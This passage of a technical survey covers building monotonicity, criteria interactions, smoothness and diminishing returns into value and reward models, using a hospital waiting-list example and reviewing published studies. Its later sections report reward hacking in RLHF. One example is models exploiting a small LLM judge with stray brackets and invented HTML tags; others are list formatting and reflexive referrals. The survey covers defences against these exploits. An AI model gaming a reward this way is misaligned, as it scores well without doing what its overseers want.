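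A network that passes the check has the same guarantee as one that is monotone by design, and it can have both positive and negative weights. In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, so inspecting the signs could not have shown that the network was monotone. The drawback is the amount of computation the search requires. Checking a two-layer network with 100 units in its first layer took under four seconds on a 48-core computer, but Liu and colleagues call an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 on–off variables. For deeper networks, they check two layers at a time. This can reject a network that is monotone overall, so they also apply the penalty to each pair of layers during training.

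Sivaraman and colleagues instead repair the network's predictions. In the hospital's case, a patient's repaired score would be the highest score the network gives to any patient of the same age who is no sicker and has waited no longer. For a sicker patient, the search covers all the same cases and more, so the maximum cannot be lower. Such repairs are often necessary. In a dataset on cars' fuel economy, an ordinary network put up to half of the cars in the wrong order relative to some counterpart. The worst figure in any dataset was 98%.

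The repair had little effect on accuracy. The mean squared error on the car data went from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on which features were constrained, and accuracy on a heart disease dataset stayed at 85%. Each prediction took a few extra seconds because a solver has to search for the maximum. A hospital that scores a few hundred patients could accept this delay, but it would be a serious obstacle for a reward model that has to score millions of responses.

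A builder can also ask a language model for monotonicity. In *Talking Trees* (2025), GPT-5 built decision trees from a prompt that specified the direction of certain features' effects. The trees scored almost perfectly on a monotonicity index, while LightGBM's constraints guaranteed a perfect score.

### Constraints on several features at once

Monotonicity in severity does not restrict how severity should compare or combine with waiting time. Gupta and colleagues define constraints that do, and show how to write them as linear inequalities between the parameters of an additive model or a lattice. As with monotonicity, after each small batch of examples the training program moves the parameters back towards values that satisfy the inequalities.

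Dominance means that one feature matters more than another. In its stricter form, monotonic dominance, the score must respond at least as strongly to severity as to waiting time at every point. Whether this holds depends on the units, since a point of severity might outweigh a week of waiting but not a month. Gupta and colleagues therefore let the builder set an exchange rate. Monotonic dominance is also very restrictive, because in an additive model the flattest part of the severity curve would have to be at least as steep as the steepest part of the waiting curve. Range dominance requires only that, for any patient, going from the lowest to the highest severity changes the score at least as much as going from the shortest to the longest wait. The four-entry lattice above satisfies this. For a patient with severity 0 and no wait, the two changes are 0.6 and 0.3.

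Two features are complements if one counts for more when the other is high. Under the Edgeworth constraint, an extra week of waiting never counts for less for a sicker patient than for a healthier one. The reverse constraint describes diminishers. In Gupta and colleagues' example, people care less about a coffee shop's rating the further away it is. Neither constraint affects an additive model, because the value of an extra week in such a model never depends on severity.

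The trapezoid constraint is a variant for two features, where one is a measurement and the other is its reliability. The hospital could use it to let a severity rating from a full examination move a patient further up or down the list than one from a phone call. Joint monotonicity requires the score to rise when two features increase together, even if one of them alone would lower it. For example, adding a hotel bed may reduce profit, but adding a bed and a guest together raises it. Gupta and colleagues also show how to train functions of several features that have a single lowest point or, with the sign reversed, a single peak.

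In their experiments, the constraints helped most when training data was scarce or cases were unfamiliar. One task was to forecast weekly sales of 811 products from sales in previous weeks. As they gave an unconstrained lattice model more past weeks, its error fell on the training data but rose on new data. Requiring the forecast to rise with past sales reduced this overfitting, and requiring recent weeks to matter more than distant ones reduced it further.

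Another model predicted how often people had installed an app. Gupta and colleagues trained it on apps in the "Family" category and tested it on all other categories. The mean squared error was 1.279 without constraints, 1.276 with monotonicity and 1.250 with dominance as well. They had tried dominance on various pairs of features and reported the best result, so the improvement of about 2% may be somewhat overstated. When the training and test apps came from the same mix of categories, the constraints made no statistically significant difference.

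On the query task, Gupta and colleagues trained on data from the United States and tested on other countries. Adding dominance and Edgeworth constraints to a monotone model reduced the error only from 0.752 to 0.750, and adding trapezoid constraints raised it to 0.764. They attribute the increase to the trapezoid's tighter restrictions on the calibrators. Training with two-feature constraints took 10–20% longer.

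### Which methods do researchers now prefer?

Recent work on monotone neural networks mostly favours designs that guarantee monotonicity and train by gradient descent, without a solver. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) propose one such design in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, where each connection has its own adjustable curve instead of a single weight. The first coefficient of each curve can take any value, and each later one equals the previous coefficient plus the exponential of a learned number. Exponentials are always positive, so the curve can only rise. A builder can plot each curve to see what its connection does.

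On accuracy, the evidence for choosing one recent design over another is weak. Most comparisons use the same few datasets, including COMPAS and a set of bank loans on which the model predicts defaults:

| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Loan accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 67.6% | 62.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | Liu and colleagues |
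| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| Ordinary network, verified | 68.8% | 65.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| Slope-limited network plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | Nolte and colleagues |
| Activation depends on sign of weight | 69.5% | 65.4% | Sartor and colleagues |
| Smooth min-max network | 69.5% | 65.5% | Krasnov and colleagues |
| Adjustable curve on each connection | 69.6% | 65.5% | Krasnov and colleagues |

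The last four methods are within 0.3 percentage points of each other on COMPAS. The test set in Liu and colleagues' split had 1,235 people, so 0.3 points is about four people. Krasnov and colleagues do not claim a general advantage. Their network scored lower than the smooth min-max network on heart disease (89.6% against 91.3%) and in both tests on chest X-rays (67.7% against 67.9%, and 68.7% against 70.1%).

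Even the gap between old and new methods is uncertain, because results depend on how carefully someone implements the older method. Networks with non-negative weights reached 67.3% on COMPAS in Liu and colleagues' 2020 tests, but 69.3% with sigmoid activations in Sartor and colleagues' table. In that table, they did better than min-max networks on most datasets. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found roughly the opposite. Basic positive-weight networks did poorly on most of its datasets, while min-max networks did well. Sartor and colleagues' accuracies for min-max networks, deep lattice networks and XGBoost on COMPAS and the loans are identical to those from 2020, so they don't show what current versions of those methods can do.

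The differences are larger on the fuel economy data, which cover only 398 cars. Sartor and colleagues report a mean squared error of 13.3 for deep lattice networks, 10.1 for min-max networks and 7.3 for their own design. Krasnov and colleagues report 6.7 for theirs, but with a spread of ±4.2.

The case for some constraint is stronger than the case for any particular method, at least when the constraint is true. Krasnov and colleagues generated data from random polynomials that rise in every input. With six inputs, the median error was 0.05 for their network and 0.02 for the smooth min-max network, compared with 16,063 for the same kind of network without constraints. An ordinary neural network would probably not have failed so badly, but their table doesn't include one.

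Researchers are also extending monotonicity to other kinds of model. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) imposes it on selected parts of a language model and reports that this improves robustness. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that the established academic methods take a fixed list of features, and proposes a design for inputs that arrive over time. The hospital would need something similar to score patients on how their severity had changed from month to month.

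If the only features are severity, waiting time and age, the hospital has little reason to use a neural network. A lattice with five grid points per feature has 125 entries, and the hospital's doctors could read all of them.

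## How are value functions with known directions learned from people's rankings?

Multi-criteria decision aiding is a branch of operations research that helps people choose among options using several criteria, such as the price, size and distance of holiday homes. Its practitioners have fitted monotone value functions to individuals' rankings since the early 1980s. Their best-known method, UTA, comes from a 1982 paper by Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos.

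*UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues, 2016) describes it as slow and mentally demanding to ask a doctor directly how many points each step of severity is worth. With UTA, the doctor instead ranks a few patients, and the analyst looks for a value function that reproduces the ranking. The doctor can usually inspect the function and revise the ranking, so the function has to make sense to the doctor as well as fit the data.

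### UTA as a linear programme

UTA uses an additive model whose curves are made of straight segments. The analyst chooses the breakpoints between segments, and UTA finds the curves' heights at those points by linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints.

Suppose the hospital leaves age aside, measures severity from 0 to 100 and waiting time from 0 to 52 weeks, and puts one breakpoint in the middle of each range. The severity curve starts at 0 and has unknown heights S50 and S100. The waiting curve starts at 0 and has unknown heights W26 and W52. A doctor ranks four patients in the order B, A, C, D:

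| Patient | Severity | Weeks waited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | 26 | S50 + W26 |
| A | 100 | 0 | S100 |
| C | 0 | 52 | W52 |
| D | 50 | 0 | S50 |

The programme has three kinds of constraint:

- The ranking requires S50 + W26 − S100 ≥ 0.05, S100 − W52 ≥ 0.05 and W52 − S50 ≥ 0.05. The margin of 0.05 stands in for "strictly better".
- Monotonicity requires 0 ≤ S50 ≤ S100 and 0 ≤ W26 ≤ W52.
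- The best possible patient scores 1, so S100 + W52 = 1.

One solution is S50 = 0.35, S100 = 0.55, W26 = 0.30 and W52 = 0.45, which gives B a score of 0.65, A 0.55, C 0.45 and D 0.35. A weighted sum could not reproduce this ranking, because B is halfway between A and C on both criteria and so would always score halfway between them.

People also give answers that no monotone function fits. Suppose the doctor had mistakenly put D first and left the others in the same order. A is sicker than D and has waited equally long, while B is as sick as D and has waited longer, so D should not come before either of them. UTA keeps the directions as hard constraints but treats the doctor's answers as soft ones. It lets each patient's score move up or down by a correction and minimises the sum of the corrections. Here the smallest possible total is 0.10, which can be reached by raising D's score by that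 amount. Every solution with that total has a severity curve that is flat from 50 to 100, so one mistake removes all the credit for being severely rather than moderately ill.

Even a consistent ranking usually fits many solutions. For example, the original ranking also fits S50 = 0.30, S100 = 0.60 and W26 = W52 = 0.40. A new patient with severity 0 who has waited 26 weeks would rank below D under the earlier solution (0.30 to 0.35) but above D under this one (0.40 to 0.30). A variant called UTA-STAR averages several extreme solutions, another picks a central one, and others keep every compatible function. The choice matters because, as Sobrie and colleagues note, the data in this field rarely exceed a few dozen records.

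Another variant, UTADIS, sorts options into ordered categories, such as urgent, soon and routine, by learning thresholds along with the curves. *A preference learning framework for multiple criteria sorting* (Liu, Kadziński and colleagues, 2019) extends this kind of sorting to uncertain judgements. For example, a doctor could assign a patient partly to "urgent" and partly to "soon", with a degree of credibility for each.

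### Why smooth the curves?

In the first solution above, each of the first 26 weeks of waiting adds about 0.012 to the score, and each later week adds about 0.006. The value of a week halves at week 26 only because the analyst put the breakpoint there. Sobrie and colleagues argue that such abrupt changes are hard to explain, especially to economists, who usually assume that trade-offs change gradually. A person could therefore find a model unconvincing even if it fits every answer they gave.

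They therefore propose two alternatives. UTA-poly uses one polynomial per criterion, and UTA-splines joins several polynomials end to end. With cubic pieces, the slope and its rate of change can both stay continuous at the joins. The analyst can also require a curve to be concave over part of its range, if the decision maker is willing to say that it is.

Monotonicity takes more work with these curves, because a cubic can pass through rising points and still dip between them. The slope has to be non-negative everywhere. Sobrie and colleagues use a theorem of Hilbert's, by which a polynomial is non-negative between v₁ and v₂ exactly when it has the form

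(x − v₁) × q(x) + (v₂ − x) × r(x)

where q and r are sums of squares. For example, let x be the share of a year that a patient has waited, and let the waiting curve be 2x − x². Its slope is 2 − 2x, which has the required form with q = 0 and r = 2, so the curve rises throughout the year. It would fall after that, but the guarantee only covers the range from 0 to 1. Semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, can search over all curves whose slopes have this form.

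Sobrie and colleagues tested the methods on eight artificial value functions with three or five criteria. They used each function to rank between 10 and 100 random options, fitted a model to that ranking, and compared how the two functions ranked 1,000 new options. Agreement improved with more ranked options, higher-degree polynomials and more pieces, although they warn that too many pieces can cause overfitting. Fitting took less than six seconds. But the simulated decision makers never made mistakes, and Sobrie and colleagues left open how many ranked options their methods need compared with ordinary UTA. The main reason to prefer smooth curves here is that people may find them easier to accept.

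### When criteria reinforce or replace one another

The main restriction of an additive model, even with smoother curves, is that the trade-off between two criteria cannot depend on a third. Suppose the hospital adds the expected benefit of surgery as a criterion, and a doctor compares a sicker patient with one who has waited longer. The doctor puts the sicker patient first if surgery would help both a great deal, but the one who has waited longer if it would barely help either. An additive model cannot reproduce both choices, because the two patients in each comparison have the same expected benefit, so its contribution cancels out.

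Severity and benefit are complements in this example. Criteria can also partly replace each other. If the hospital records both a doctor's rating of severity and the patient's own rating of pain, two high ratings may largely reflect the same fact, and adding them would count it twice. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (Liu, Kadziński and colleagues, 2019) gives the similar example of the number and speed of a computer's processor cores.

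The Choquet integral handles both cases by giving a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each criterion alone. These weights form a capacity, written ν. The empty group has weight 0, the group of all criteria has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers its weight. For two criteria scored from 0 to 1,

C = lower score + (higher score − lower score) × ν(criterion with the higher score)

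Both criteria reach the lower score, so that score counts in full. Only one criterion exceeds it, so the excess is multiplied by that criterion's own weight. With more criteria, the calculation takes the scores from lowest to highest and multiplies each increase by the weight of the group of criteria that reach it.

Let severity alone have weight 0.2 and benefit alone 0.3. Patient X has severity 0.9 and benefit 0.3, and patient Y has severity 0.5 and benefit 0.6:

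- X scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.
- Y scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.53.

A plain average would put X first, by 0.60 to 0.55. The Choquet integral puts Y first because the separate weights add up to only 0.5, so a patient needs a reasonable score on both criteria to do well. If the separate weights were 0.8 and 0.7, one high score could largely replace the other, and X would rank first, by 0.78 to 0.57.

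The integral is monotone because adding a criterion to a group can never lower the group's capacity, ν. With two criteria, an extra point on the higher-scoring one adds its ν to the overall score, and an extra point on the lower-scoring one adds 1 minus that ν. Neither amount can be negative. The rule consists of linear inequalities, so if the scores on each criterion are already known, the analyst can fit the capacity to a ranking about as easily as in UTA.

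Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, describes how the weights can also make a criterion a veto, by giving weight 0 to every group of criteria that lacks it. If benefit were a veto, a patient whom surgery could not help would score 0 however ill they were. The score would still be monotone in severity, because it would stay at 0, not fall, as severity rose. The hospital could then turn away such patients without giving up the severity constraint, provided it can measure benefit.

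### The common-scale problem

A capacity on n criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 free weights, which is 6 for three criteria and 1,022 for ten. Most applications therefore use the 2-additive version, which allows interactions only between pairs. Its score is a weighted sum of the individual scores and the smaller and larger scores in each pair, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For instance, 0.4 × waiting + 0.6 × the smaller of severity and benefit can reproduce both of the doctor's answers above.

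Taking the smaller of severity and benefit assumes the two are on a common scale. Suppose the hospital replaced each benefit score with its square root, which doesn't change how patients rank on benefit. X's benefit would become 0.55 and Y's 0.77, and with the original weights X would beat Y by 0.62 to 0.58. An additive model that learns its curves would adjust the benefit curve to compensate. Timonin considers a common scale a very strong assumption that analysts can rarely justify. He cites an analysis of hotel reviews that treats four stars for location as equal to four stars for other criteria, although reviewers may mean only to rank hotels within each criterion.

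The analyst could also learn the scales from the rankings, but the unknown weights would then multiply unknown scores. This makes the problem non-convex and hard to solve, and Timonin found only a few attempts, all approximate and on small examples. More data might not determine the weights either. If none of the criteria interact, the integral is an ordinary sum. Halving a criterion's weight while doubling its curve then leaves the sum unchanged, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which criterion is most important.

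### Do interactions improve predictions?

Liu, Kadziński and colleagues compared four monotone models on nine public datasets, where the task is to sort cases into two to five ordered classes. Two of the models were UTADIS and a Choquet integral. The third was their own additive model, which uses regularisation to discourage large parameters and keep the curves smoother. The fourth added a bonus or penalty for pairs of interacting criteria. To keep it monotone, they require that no penalty exceed the value that a step on either criterion would otherwise add.

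| Dataset | Cases | Criteria | UTADIS | Choquet | Regularised additive | Additive with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Den Bosch | 120 | 8 | 82.5% | 85.3% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| CPU | 209 | 6 | 92.5% | 92.7% | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| Breast cancer | 278 | 7 | 71.1% | 72.9% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| Fuel economy | 392 | 7 | 84.3% | 88.4% | 88.6% | 89.4% |
| Employee selection | 488 | 4 | 86.1% | 89.4% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
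| Mammography | 830 | 5 | 82.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Employee acceptance | 1,000 | 4 | 81.1% | 83.4% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Lecturer evaluation | 1,000 | 4 | 83.0% | 90.1% | 89.6% | 91.7% |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 6 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 94.2% |

The Choquet model beat UTADIS on every dataset, by about three percentage points on average. But the regularised additive model came within 0.3 points of the Choquet model on average and beat it on four datasets. Much of UTADIS's disadvantage therefore seems to come from how it fits its curves rather than from its lack of interactions between criteria. The Choquet model was also at a disadvantage, because Liu, Kadziński and colleagues put all criteria on a common scale by assuming that every criterion's curve had the same shape.

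The last two columns give a cleaner test of interactions, because the models in them differ in little else. Interactions improved accuracy on all nine datasets, by 2.3 points on average. The true gain may be a little smaller, since the table shows only the most accurate version of each of their models. Several of the datasets, such as fuel economy and mammography, also concern facts rather than people's values.

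Better predictions do not show which criteria interact. Liu, Kadziński and colleagues also modelled the Polish science ministry's grading of 282 research units in the humanities and social sciences, using four criteria. The additive model classified 95.6% of units correctly. Two versions with interactions, which differed only in the formula for the bonus or penalty, reached 96.0% and 95.9%. In one version, scientific activity overlapped with material effects, and scientific potential with non-material effects. In the other, activity and non-material effects reinforced each other, while potential overlapped with material effects. The two versions had no interacting pair in common, so it would be rash to treat either as a description of the ministry's values.

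### Choquet integrals over readable concepts

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses Choquet integrals as the layers of a neural network that classifies images. Each input measures how well the image matches a readable concept, such as "muzzle" or "license plate", according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A first layer of 2-additive integrals combines the concepts into eight intermediate scores, and a second layer combines these into a score for each class. The weights are positive and add up to 1 by construction, so the network is monotone and ordinary gradient descent can train it.

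CLIP's concept scores overlap heavily. For example, "tail" can score highly for a photograph of a cat's face. Training tended to group related concepts, so that one intermediate score drew on "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another on "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine". Compared with other concept-based methods, the network was the most accurate on two of four datasets and second on the other two. On one of the datasets where it came second, a task with 200 bird species, its accuracy was 34.2%, against 35.8% for the best method.

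A builder can remove a concept after training by setting all its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a spurious attribute. Removing the background concepts raised overall accuracy from 84.6% to 89.5%. It also raised accuracy on the worst group, the group of images with the lowest accuracy, from 46.5% to 68.3%, though with a spread of about 10 points between runs. On a dataset of faces in which gender was the spurious attribute, the worst group's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 37.8%, but a method that needs group labels during training reached 47.2%. Because the concept scores overlap, the remaining scores may still contain some information about a removed concept.

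Monotonicity also limits what the network can express. A concept can never lower a class's score, so the absence of ears cannot directly raise the score for "car". These networks predict the contents of images, not human judgements, but a value model with the same design would have a similar limitation. It could not lower an answer's score for rudeness unless the builder had included politeness as a concept or reversed the rudeness scale.

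### What the analyst has to supply

All these methods need a list of criteria drawn up in advance, and the list has to be fairly short if criteria can interact. Liu, Kadziński and colleagues' model with interactions took about 50 seconds to fit with four criteria and about 1,000 seconds with eight, even though they allowed each criterion to interact with at most one other. Their additive model took about 20 seconds in both cases. Kazmierczak and colleagues used up to 226 concepts, but the number of weights in each of their first-layer integrals is the square of the number of concepts, so 226 concepts require 51,076 weights. They consider this impractical for vocabularies of tens of thousands of concepts.

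The analyst usually has to supply the direction of each criterion too, although some methods allow for criteria whose direction is unknown. The tests above do not show what happens when a direction is wrong, because Sobrie and colleagues generated their data from monotone functions, and Liu, Kadziński and colleagues chose datasets where monotonicity was a reasonable assumption. The hospital could use UTA for severity and waiting time straight away. Before adding age, it would have to decide whether being older should raise or lower a patient's priority, and the doctors' rankings could not correct a wrong choice.

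## How are smoothness and diminishing returns built in?

Smoothness and diminishing returns, unlike monotonicity, depend on the scale of the scores. A model trained on comparisons gets its scale from an assumption, the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a given gap between two scores means the same chance of preferring the higher-scoring option whether both scores are high or low.

The choice of scale can decide whether returns diminish. Suppose 90% of people would treat a patient who has waited 26 weeks before one who has just joined the list, and 75% would treat a patient who has waited 52 weeks before one who has waited 26. In Bradley–Terry scores, the first half-year of waiting adds 2.2 and the second adds 1.1, so returns diminish. Freedman and colleagues' strengths are the exponentials of these scores and predict the same choices, but they rise from 1 to 9 to 27. The first half-year then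 adds 8 and the second adds 18, so returns increase.

The Bradley–Terry scale also measures how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much better it is. If two patients are otherwise identical, nearly everyone might pick the one who has waited a day longer, even though a day hardly matters. A hospital that limits the gaps between such scores is assuming that people agree more when the difference matters more.

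### Limiting how fast the score can change

The builder can limit the slope of a curve made of straight segments by limiting the difference in height between neighbouring breakpoints. If the waiting curve has a breakpoint every 10 weeks and the limit is 0.1 per week, neighbouring heights may differ by at most 1. Diminishing returns requires each step to be no larger than the one before. Both rules are linear inequalities, so an analyst can add them to UTA's linear programme.

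For a neural network, the builder can limit how much each layer stretches the distance between two inputs, as Nolte and colleagues do. If one layer at most doubles that distance, the next at most triples it and the activation doesn't stretch it, the network's slope is at most six. Dividing the network's output by six gives a Lipschitz bound of 1. The network's steepest slope is often well below the product of the layers' limits, so the constraint can be tighter than the builder intended.

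A gradient penalty is a soft alternative. Training adds λ times the average squared slope of the score with respect to the inputs, calculated at a sample of cases, to the loss. Squaring favours gradual changes, because a rise of 10 within one week contributes 100, while the same rise spread over ten weeks contributes 10 × 1², or 10. The penalty covers only the sampled cases, so the score could be flat at sampled cases of 11 and 13 weeks and still jump at 12.

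A Gaussian process expresses smoothness as a prior belief. Before any judgements come in, it gives the scores of any set of patients a joint normal distribution in which similar patients have strongly correlated scores. A common formula for the correlation between the scores of two patients whose waits differ by d weeks is exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where the builder chooses the length scale ℓ. With ℓ at 10 weeks, the correlation is 0.88 for patients 5 weeks apart and 0.01 for patients 30 weeks apart. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the prior gives a 4% chance that the scores of two patients 5 weeks apart differ by more than 1.

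People's choices then update this belief through the Bradley–Terry formula. A judgement about someone who has waited 20 weeks shifts the scores of patients at 15 and 25 weeks but hardly affects anyone at 50, much as Fageot and colleagues' penalty spreads the effect of a judgement to similar options. The method also estimates how uncertain each score is, which would help the hospital decide which patients to ask about next. However, exact computation time grows with the cube of the number of cases, and an ordinary Gaussian process can still produce scores that fall as severity rises.

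### What smoothness costs at a real threshold

Suppose surgery cannot help anyone above severity 90, and the correct score drops by 10 at that point. If the model's slope cannot exceed 5 per point of severity, the drop has to spread over at least 2 points. The closest fit starts to fall at 89 and reaches the bottom at 91, so it is wrong by about 5 just above and just below the threshold.

The error is serious for patients near the threshold. Two patients at severities of 89.9 and 90.1 should be 10 apart, so people would choose the first practically every time. The model can separate them by at most 1, so it would predict that more than a quarter of choices go the other way. Raising the limit would reduce the error but allow sudden jumps everywhere else. If the hospital knows where the threshold is, it would be better to add a yes-or-no feature for whether surgery can help and exempt that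 feature from the limit. Moral thresholds, such as a patient's refusal of treatment, would need the same exemption.

### Smoothness from one step to the next

When a reward model scores each step of an agent's behaviour, a builder can also limit how much the reward changes over time. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes LEOPARD, a method that learns a reward from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour and from ranked demonstrations of good or bad behaviour. LEOPARD adds the average squared change in reward between successive steps to its loss. For three steps with rewards of 1, 3 and 2, this is (2² + 1²) / 2 = 2.5.

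Under this penalty, two nearly identical situations can still have very different rewards, as long as one never directly follows the other. Brown and colleagues use the penalty to make learning easier for the agent. When the reward changes gradually, the agent can tell when it is getting closer to the goal.

One of the four test tasks, Cliff Walking, has a real threshold. The agent loses 1 point per step, loses 100 if it walks off a cliff, and gains 5 for each step it spends at the goal. In a run of 250 steps, a single fall changes the true reward by 99 twice, once down and once back up. The smoothing penalty on the correct reward function would be about 79 for that run, compared with about 0.1 for a run that reaches the goal without falling. The smoothing term therefore pushes the learner away from the correct function where mistakes lose the most reward.

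LEOPARD outperformed two other approaches on all four tasks when given both comparisons and good demonstrations. On a simulated running task, it scored 5,650, against 1,540 for the best alternative. But with demonstrations alone, an older method called DeepIRL did better on Cliff Walking, scoring 849 at its best setting against LEOPARD's 580. Brown and colleagues also excluded 3 of LEOPARD's 16 runs on that task because repeated falls caused very large losses, and they excluded none of DeepIRL's.

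A blurred cliff would produce this pattern. But the pattern might also be due to chance, since the standard errors were 102 and 199, or to one of the many other differences between the methods. Brown and colleagues write that the smoothing term works well in practice, but they don't report a comparison of LEOPARD with and without it (an ablation), so we don't know how much it contributed to the good or bad results.

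### Flatness in a model's parameters

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change how a language model learns from a reward model, but leave the reward model itself unchanged. They aim to reduce reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward to score highly without doing what people want. They argue that hacks are often sharp peaks, where a response scores highly but close variants of it do not. If people's true values are smooth, a sharp peak must be an error in the reward.

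To avoid such peaks, they look for flat solutions. A solution is flat if small changes to the language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, barely change its average reward. The training program maximises

average reward − γ × (squared length of the reward's gradient in the parameters)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Smoothness in inputs concerns how a score changes when the response changes, whereas flatness concerns how the average score changes when the language model does. Ackermann and colleagues prove a connection between the two, but only for continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a true reward that obeys a Lipschitz bound. Text is not continuous, and there is no agreed measure of the distance between two responses, so for language models the case rests on experiments.

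Estimating the penalty takes two gradient calculations, one at the current parameters and one a small step away. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a minor increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which keeps the language model's outputs close to those of the model it started from. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two penalties on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters:

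| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School maths, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
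| School maths, automatic answer check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The instruction figures are win rates against reference responses, as scored by GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the training preferences, and the maths figures are the share of correct answers. The gain was largest where the reward was easiest to exploit. The judge there was a small language model that had access to the correct answer, but without a penalty, models learned to exploit it with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%.

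The last two rows are harder to explain this way, because the gradient penalty helped even though an automatic check of the final answer leaves little room for hacking. Ackermann and colleagues point out that part of this reward was for correct formatting, and that without the penalty the smaller model concentrated on this easier part. Alternatively, the penalty may simply make training more stable. The most direct evidence for their account comes from a separate summarisation experiment with no explicit penalty, in which the gradient, the sharpness of the solution and the reward model's error rose and then fell together within each phase of training.

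Flatness does not protect against errors that are themselves flat, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a reward model that adds a little reward for each extra sentence has no sharp peak to avoid. The assumption that values are smooth is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

### Diminishing returns in the reward

Hackers of a reward model benefit from scores that can rise without limit. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, therefore bend the whole score. They take a reward r from a trained Bradley–Terry model and replace it with

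u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the sigmoid and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Since σ(r − r_ref) is the chance that people prefer the response to the reference, u is the logarithm of that chance. Improving a response from 5 points below the reference to 4 below adds 0.99 to u, while going from 4 above to 5 above adds 0.01. No response can score more than 0, however large r becomes.

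The transformation keeps the order of responses to a prompt, but it changes what the language model learns because training weighs the reward against a KL penalty. In theory, training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(u/γ), where γ is now the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With γ = 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by 10 if it uses raw rewards, and by 1.01 if it uses transformed rewards. A learned reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart reliably, so the smaller shift is safer.

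The reference is needed because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Without it, a constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt could push them all onto the flat part of the curve. In Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' tests, bending the score around a fixed value of zero did worse than using raw rewards. Subtracting the reference without bending the score had no effect.

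This kind of diminishing returns comes from a design choice, not from evidence about people's values. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues define a good response as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference, and they want the language model to favour responses in proportion to their chance of being good. The log-sigmoid is the function that achieves this. The builder decides where returns start to diminish by choosing the reference. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the original model's responses.

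Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, adding up the transformed rewards for several properties gives the log of the probability that the response is good in all of them, provided the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. The hospital could combine need and benefit in this way. Suppose people prefer patient X to a reference patient 90% of the time on each criterion, and patient Y 45% of the time on need and 99% on benefit. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both patients, but the products are 0.81 for X and 0.45 for Y, so X ranks first on the transformed score. As with the Choquet integral, a high score on one criterion no longer makes up for a low score on another.

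The independence assumption fails if criteria overlap, as a doctor's rating of severity and a patient's rating of pain may do. If the two always agreed and each had a 50% chance of being good, the chance that both were good would be 50%, but the formula would give 25%.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using about 86,000 comparisons of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. At every distance from the original model, training on transformed rewards gave higher win rates than training on raw ones, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model. It also produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. Models trained this way relied less on two shortcuts that had raised raw rewards: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

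The transformation also improved results when the researchers aimed for both helpfulness and harmlessness, even against the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. The advantage appeared even when they only drew up to 191 responses from the original model and kept the one with the highest combined score. Little reward hacking occurs in that setting, so most of the gain probably came from requiring responses to be both helpful and harmless. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the one used in training, so the two may have shared some mistakes.

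Diminishing returns cannot correct a wrong ranking of responses. Suppose an honest response scores 3 points above the reference and a hack scores 20 points above it. The transformation shrinks the hack's advantage from 17 points to 0.05, so training the language model with a reasonable KL penalty does little to favor the hack. But a system that samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest single reward will choose the hack with or without the transformation.

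### Protection when the values are uncertain

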